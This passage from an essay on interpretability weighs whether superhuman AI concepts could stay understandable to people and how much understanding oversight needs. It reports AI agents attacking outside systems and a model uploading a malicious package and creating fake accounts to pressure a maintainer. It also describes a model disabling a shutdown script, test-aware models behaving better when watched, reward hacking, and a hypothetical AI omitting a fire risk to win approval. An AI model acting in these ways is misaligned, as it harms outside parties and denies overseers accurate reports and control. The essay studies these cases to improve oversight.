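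Finding only readable features is much better evidence against machine-only concepts when the features are chosen at random. Suppose that a fifth of the features in a dictionary stand for machine-only concepts. If researchers publish only the features they can read, all the published features will be readable whether or not the model has machine-only concepts. If they choose 100 features at random, the chance that all of them will be readable is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion.

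But labelling is biased towards familiar concepts, which weakens the evidence from even a random sample. If nine out of ten of the machine-only features received a familiar label that scored well, only 2 per cent of the dictionary would look unreadable. A random sample of 100 features would include no unreadable ones about 13 per cent of the time. If it did include two or three, researchers would probably think they were noise.

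Still, researchers can find features they didn't expect. When Templeton and colleagues told Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although models of this kind can't forget something on request. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers set this feature to twice its usual maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and said that it couldn't forget it. The researchers noted that they might not have thought to look for such a feature.

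The discovery was real, and the intervention makes it hard to argue that the label is misleading. But internal conflict is a familiar idea that people often write about in the kind of text Sonnet learned from. The evidence supports the claim that much of what these methods find in current language models is understandable, but not that all of it is, and it gives even less support for extending the claim to the parts they miss.

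### Treating size as capability

Between 2023 and 2026, interpretability researchers went from studying a model with 512 neurons to studying models with a trillion parameters. Superhuman systems are not necessarily further along this scale, because a system can be superhuman without being large. AlphaZero's network is tiny compared with modern language models, yet grandmasters could learn from it.

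Suppose one researcher expects machine-only concepts to stay rare however capable models become. Another expects them to stay rare until models reach human level and then to multiply, as Olah did in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Both would predict familiar concepts in every model less capable than people, so finding them there gives no reason to prefer either view, no matter how many such models researchers examine or how large the models are. Only systems that outperform people can settle the disagreement, and the evidence from those is thin. Grandmasters apparently learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, while most features in protein models match nothing on biologists' lists.

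The trend itself is unclear. Most published results come from different models, methods and tests, so they don't form a series. Where researchers have used one method across a range of model sizes, the results differ between studies. OpenAI's 2023 scores for neuron descriptions fell sharply as the models grew. Larger models in the GPT-4 series needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. But in Cammarata's retrained image networks, neurons seemed to stay coherent over a 300-fold range of sizes.

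Amodei is betting on a trend over time. This makes some sense, because methods improve as well as models, but the bet depends on methods improving faster. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that interpretability can catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models is so much more complex than the last. It guesses that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth as far along as it would have to be to solve the big problems. The range spans a factor of 100, so it is a judgement rather than a measurement, as is Amodei's figure of five to ten years.

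Even if the trend continued, "understandable" would have a new meaning in the conclusion. People can understand each of a system's features without understanding the system. There may also be too much to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding benchmark targeted an outside company's systems instead. The agents' reasoning was in ordinary English, including a remark that the hack was "outside intended scope", so investigators didn't need conceptual reach to understand it. But according to VandeHei and Allen, there was so much evidence that the investigators had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents".

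### The best case for the argument

A defender can fairly reply that people have been too pessimistic before. Amodei recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could understand what happens inside these models. In 2023, Anthropic's own researchers thought that training a dictionary for a large model might cost more than training the model. A useful dictionary for one layer turned out to cost a small fraction of that. Templeton and colleagues also trained their dictionaries only on text, yet many of the features responded to pictures of the same things they responded to in text.

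Some apparent failures have also turned out to be misunderstandings. Templeton and colleagues mention Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for simple directions representing whether each square held a black or a white piece, and their failure to find them seemed to be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda and others then found directions representing whether each piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. They succeeded because they already had the right concept and only had to think of trying it. This limits how much the example helps a defender who argues that many supposedly alien concepts will turn out the same way.

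The sceptics' record is better on narrower questions. On 5 May 2024, before the Sonnet paper appeared, Casper published a list of ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might achieve, with a probability for each. By Casper's count, the paper achieved three, which were the only ones Casper had given a probability above 50%. The paper did not show, for example, that dictionaries could match competing methods at finding and removing a harmful behaviour.

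Casper also scored the paper, adding 1 − *p* for each achievement with probability *p* and subtracting *p* for each failure. The total came to −0.74, which Casper presented as underperformance. This total is just the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities, so Casper had expected about 3.74 achievements and counted 3, a small shortfall. The predictions are more interesting as evidence that a critic could foresee fairly well what the methods would and wouldn't do. Pessimists were wrong about whether the methods would run on large models, but Casper was right that a paper showing this would not also show that the methods beat the alternatives.

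The defender's other point is that engineering scale is a precondition. If a method can't run on a large superhuman system, it can't make that system's concepts understandable either. Learning that a precondition holds should therefore raise anyone's confidence in conceptual reach, and probability theory gives the amount:

P(reach | scale) = P(reach) / P(scale)

Someone who gave engineering scale a 50 per cent chance and conceptual reach a 10 per cent chance should raise the second figure to 20 per cent on learning that the methods run. That large increase shows why the Sonnet result was rightly exciting in 2024. It can happen only once, because when that person is already 95 per cent sure that the methods run, the probability of conceptual reach is 19 per cent, and complete certainty would add only one point. Another demonstration on a larger language model would therefore add very little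 to the probability of conceptual reach.

### The opposite error

Most of what people want to find in current models is not alien. People who see the gap in this argument are therefore wrong if they conclude that the present work is useless because interpretability might fail on alien concepts.

If Anyone Builds It gives an example from late 2024, when language models often answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. The research group Transluce had collected the texts that most strongly activated each neuron in a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained another model to summarise them. When Llama gave the wrong answer, the researchers looked at which neurons were most active on the word "bigger". Some were related to the September 11 attacks, and others to dates and Bible verses, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, Llama answered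 correctly.

Yudkowsky, who thinks AI systems are deeply alien, applauded the demonstration. He had never seen anyone find a faulty influence inside a language model and remove it to correct the answer. He also pointed out that a similar mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. Although he and his co-writers are among the most pessimistic people in AI, about a decade ago they told a major foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to. They would still give that advice.

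Casper is similar in this respect, and thinks sparse autoencoders could well provide useful clues even though Anthropic had not yet shown that they beat other methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closer to dismissing the field, arguing that more than a decade of effort suggests its aims might not translate into practice. But their objection is about complexity rather than alien concepts, so it should be judged separately.

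A system can outperform people and still be comprehensible to them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, could beat the world champion, and its engineers could have explained what any number in it meant. But they had designed it by hand, so it is a poor guide to systems that learn. Even if the four-step argument fails, its conclusion could still be true. Better methods, or the kind of universality that Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope for, might make superhuman systems understandable for reasons unrelated to past progress on size.

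### What would show whether the trend continues

A good test would vary capability while keeping size fixed. AlphaZero suits this because its network stayed the same size while its play improved from beginner to far beyond human level. Researchers could take versions from several stages of training, identify the features people understand in each, remove the other features and see how well the network still plays. A feature would count as understood only if people could predict when it is active in positions they hadn't seen, not just give it a plausible label.

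The invented ratings below show two possible outcomes. The best human players are rated a little above 2,800.

| Whole network | Understood features only, if the trend continues | Understood features only, if it stops near human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| 2,700 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 3,400 | 3,300 | 2,750 |

In the middle column, people's understanding keeps up with the program. In the last column, it keeps up only until the program surpasses them, and they can't explain most of what makes it superhuman. The first two rows are the same in both columns, so researchers who tested only the weaker versions couldn't tell which outcome to expect. They would also need a control, because removing many features can damage a network whether or not anyone understands those features. They could remove random features that had the same total effect on the activations and compare the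 loss of strength.

Language models allow a different comparison, because a single model may be better than specialists at some mathematical problems and worse at others. Researchers could trace its answers to both kinds and measure how much of the influence passes through features that people understand. The model's size and the dictionary would be the same for both. A much lower share on the problems where the model outperforms specialists would count against the claim that the trend will continue. But difficult problems also tend to involve rarer concepts, which dictionaries often lack even when people know them well, so the researchers would have to choose problems on equally obscure subjects.

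In biology, the most worrying result would be a feature that several independently trained protein models share, that clearly improves their predictions, and that biologists still can't explain after years of experiments. If biologists explained most of the unmatched features they seriously investigated, that would be good evidence for the trend.

A bad result in any of these tests would show that understanding had fallen behind capability, but not that the concepts were impossible for people to grasp. Researchers could then try to teach the unexplained features to experts and include a control group, which the grandmaster study lacked. They should also publish their predictions in advance, as Casper did, because almost any result can look like steady progress in hindsight.

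## How much conceptual reach the oversight of AI needs

If such tests went badly, superhuman systems would do things for reasons that people couldn't follow. How much that would matter for safety depends on what overseers need to know. A bank's fraud team can find out that a trader is hiding losses without understanding the trader's mathematics. People who oversee AI might also manage with familiar concepts, if those concepts cover the behaviour that worries them.

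### Why deception may stay within human concepts

Much of the worry about advanced AI is that a system might deceive the people overseeing it. To do this deliberately, the system has to work out what they believe, what evidence they will see and what they will conclude from it. People already have concepts for all of this, and language models learn from text with many examples of lies, alibis and suspicion. People may therefore be able to interpret the features behind a deceptive plan even when they can't interpret those for the plan's subject matter.

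Suppose an AI designs a battery using chemistry that no chemist understands. It predicts that the batteries will start to catch fire after about 400 charges, but the company's safety test stops at 200. Training has rewarded the AI for getting designs approved. The AI accurately reports that no battery failed the test, but leaves out its prediction. While it writes the report, four features are active.

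| What the feature stands for | Can overseers read it? |
|---|---|
| A property of the electrolyte that no chemist has described | No |
| Fire | Yes |
| The reviewers don't know about this | Yes |
| The reviewers would reject the design if they knew | Yes |

The overseers can't tell why the batteries will burn, but the other three features give them good reason to hold the design back and charge some batteries 500 times. They can catch the omission without understanding the chemistry, though they would need to understand it to repair the design.

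This works only if the dictionary contains those three features and their labels are right. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate between researchers from the time of GPT-4, one participant points out that a neuron that responds to French text might do something inexplicable that only comes up in French. Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" might respond to one kind of deception but not to the kind that matters.

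The argument also wrongly assumes that deception always requires a model of the victim. Some butterflies have wing spots that frighten birds by looking like eyes. Natural selection kept these patterns because they worked, and no butterfly has to know what a bird believes. Training that rewards approval could similarly favour reports that mislead reviewers, even if the system never represents what the reviewers think.

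An AI might not model people the way humans do. If it predicted approval from thousands of small cues in wording and timing, its concept of a persuasive report would be too large for a person to grasp. Overseers might find a feature that meant roughly "they will accept this" without being able to tell whether the AI was informing them or manipulating them.

In a real case from July 2026, the deception was easy to understand. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) says that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says that no real-world harm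 resulted. Fake accounts are useful only if the maintainer believes they are real, so the plan depended on the idea that people can hold false beliefs, which everyone understands.

### A harmful plan with no deceit in it

A plan can also be harmful when the system isn't hiding anything. Suppose an AI manages fertiliser and irrigation for a farming region, and the farmers have asked it for the largest possible harvests over the next five years. It relies on a feature, Q, that represents a property of soil microbes no biologist has described. A plan that lowers Q from 0.8 to 0.3 makes harvests 6 per cent larger for those five years, but in the ninth year the soil stops supporting crops.

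The AI reports the correct value of Q every month. A monitor for deception detects nothing because the AI isn't deceiving anyone. The overseers approve the plan because they don't know what a low Q does to soil.

How much conceptual reach overseers need depends on whether the AI predicts the collapse. If it does, they could ask whether the region will still grow wheat in ten years. Wheat is a familiar concept, so an honest answer would reveal the danger without explaining Q. Similarly, a direct translator, if researchers could train one, would honestly report whether the diamond is still in the vault.

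If the AI looks only five years ahead, it may not represent the collapse at all, and even a perfect translator couldn't extract a prediction that the AI never made. The overseers would have to work out the danger themselves, and they would need to understand Q to do that from the plan. In this version, the harm gets past the overseers because they lack conceptual reach.

Any harm people care about will probably show up eventually as something they understand, such as failed harvests, illness or deaths, but overseers want to know beforehand. Instead of trying to understand the plan, they could try it on a few farms and wait ten years. But developers under commercial pressure may not wait that long, and some actions can't be tried on a small scale first.

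AI models have already caused harm without an evident plan to deceive, although the ideas involved were ordinary. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

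Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, but found no attempt to conceal what the model had done. A monitor that checked only for plans to deceive the overseers could easily have missed this behavior, even though "real", "simulated" and "reckless" are all human concepts. Overseers therefore need more than a deception detector even for systems whose concepts they share.

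### Why two research teams changed course

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved towards work for which partial understanding may be enough. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The team now starts from a safety goal, which it calls a North Star. It then picks a proxy task, which is a problem on current models that gives measurable evidence of progress towards that goal. For example, if the team wants to be able to detect hidden goals in future systems, researchers can train a model to have a secret goal and see whether colleagues who don't know it can find it.

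The team also tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. This looked like a desire for self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

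A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's interpretability team had also been aiming for complete reverse engineering. It now focuses more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing how models think at other levels of abstraction.

The two teams give rather different reasons.

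| Team | Reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Dictionaries leave an error that "shows no signs of going away" | Coverage |
| Google DeepMind | Long reasoning, random sampling and the use of outside tools make behaviour much harder to trace | Coverage and cost |
| Google DeepMind | When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret | Faithfulness |
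| Google DeepMind | Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough at frontier size | Cost |
| Anthropic | Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down | Demand for tools that read activations |
| Anthropic | Developers have to explain real incidents of misbehaviour | Demand for usable answers |
| Anthropic | Developers need to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment | Demand for usable answers |

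Google DeepMind's disappointing results with dictionaries also contributed. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues now think they would have learned faster by testing whether dictionaries were useful.

None of these reasons is that models use concepts people can't understand. But this is weak evidence that such concepts are rare, because researchers who can't account for a large part of a model have more immediate problems than whether people could understand the missing part.

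Nanda, Engels and colleagues come closest to the question when they discuss future systems. They think near-complete reverse engineering "is not needed" for AI to go well. They also expect that, if powerful AI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will look much like current language models. That would favour methods tested on current models. But a system with the same architecture as today's models, trained on much the same text, could still form new concepts in chemistry if its developers also rewarded it for designing batteries.

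Anthropic's concern about unwritten reasoning is indirectly connected to conceptual reach. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unwritten reasoning doesn't have to fit human words, but it may still be ordinary, as when Sonnet 4.5 silently worked out 3² − 2.

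### What partial tools have contributed

Nanda, Engels and colleagues take their main example of useful partial understanding from Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in Sonnet's activations related to being tested. When they subtracted this direction as the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The researchers were able to weaken Sonnet's tendency to act on recognising a test without being able to explain how it recognised one.

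The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour. Subtracting it could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda, Engels and colleagues don't think this happened, but they say researchers need to check for it. Either way, the zero was a poor guide to how the model would behave outside a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used natural language autoencoders on a related problem, finding cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They confirmed these findings with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the autoencoder did better than the comparison agents, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

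Partial tools may also work as routine monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Goodfire built probes that detect this signal as a model runs. The approach is plausible because people understand cheating and can label examples of it, though outside tests would be valuable.

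Interpretability contributed much less to the investigation of Mythos 5 and PyPI. Anthropic's analysis of the activations only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. Resampling provided stronger evidence. The researchers restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and edited what it saw to see whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

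In a simulated exercise based on the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic could measure this without reading the models' activations.

But methods that rely on text had a weakness here too. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, they missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A reliable way to tell whether the model itself took its surroundings to be real would have been valuable, and it would have required better coverage and faithfulness but no new concepts.

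Investigators of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents seem not to have used interpretability. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the evaluator METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its researchers couldn't either. OpenAI also said that its usual monitoring of written reasoning, which wasn't running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into the outside company's systems. If so, OpenAI could have caught the attack in time with a monitor it already had.

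### Systems near human level and far beyond it

Overseers of a roughly human-level system can check most of its work given enough time, and they probably share most of its concepts. They can also combine several imperfect checks. The podcaster Rob Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda, recorded in July 2025, that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people "muddle through", provided that other techniques cover what is missed.

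Such a tool would have a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, chance of detecting a given concept at a given moment. If a harmful plan relied on three concepts and the tool's misses were independent, the tool would miss all three only 0.19³ of the time, or about 0.7 per cent. But if all three were among the tenth of concepts that the tool can never detect, it would miss them every time, however long it ran.

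The value of the tool therefore depends on which concepts it can't detect. In a human-level system, these might be a fairly random set of rare concepts, so most plans would also involve something the tool could detect. In a system far beyond human level, they might include most of the concepts that make the system superhuman, and detecting the same 90 per cent of concepts would then provide much less safety.

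*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* raises a similar problem about measures of performance. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, achieves most of GPT-4's performance at predicting ordinary text. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation capturing less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor. An explanation could therefore score very high on this measure and still leave out everything that was new about GPT-4.

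The other side replied that the differences that matter for safety probably come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails. Researchers could then concentrate on those places instead of trying to explain 99 per cent of everything. For a superhuman system, they would study the places where it does better than any expert, which are also where it is most likely to use a machine-only concept.

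How much overseers need to understand about such a system depends partly on whether they can get honest answers from it. If they had a trustworthy translator, they could ask about the consequences of its plans in human terms, and might not need to understand how the system had predicted them. Otherwise, they would have to understand the system's concepts, test its plans slowly on a small scale, or reject plans they couldn't follow. Rejecting those plans would be safer, but would give up many of the benefits of a superhuman system.

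Nanda, Engels and colleagues suggest using current models to rehearse for a future in which people can't judge a system's outputs for themselves. Researchers would investigate a model without looking at its outputs, which they could show only to a weaker model. But the concepts inside the model would still be mostly human, so success wouldn't show that the method could work on unfamiliar ones.

Chess would allow a harder test. Researchers could train a strong program to occasionally make bad moves that only grandmasters would notice. Club players would have to flag those moves using the program's activations, and grandmasters would check their answers. The program wouldn't need to represent an opponent's beliefs or hide anything, so searching for deceit wouldn't help. If the club players could reliably flag the bad moves without understanding what was wrong with them, overseers might need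 less conceptual reach than the soil example suggests.
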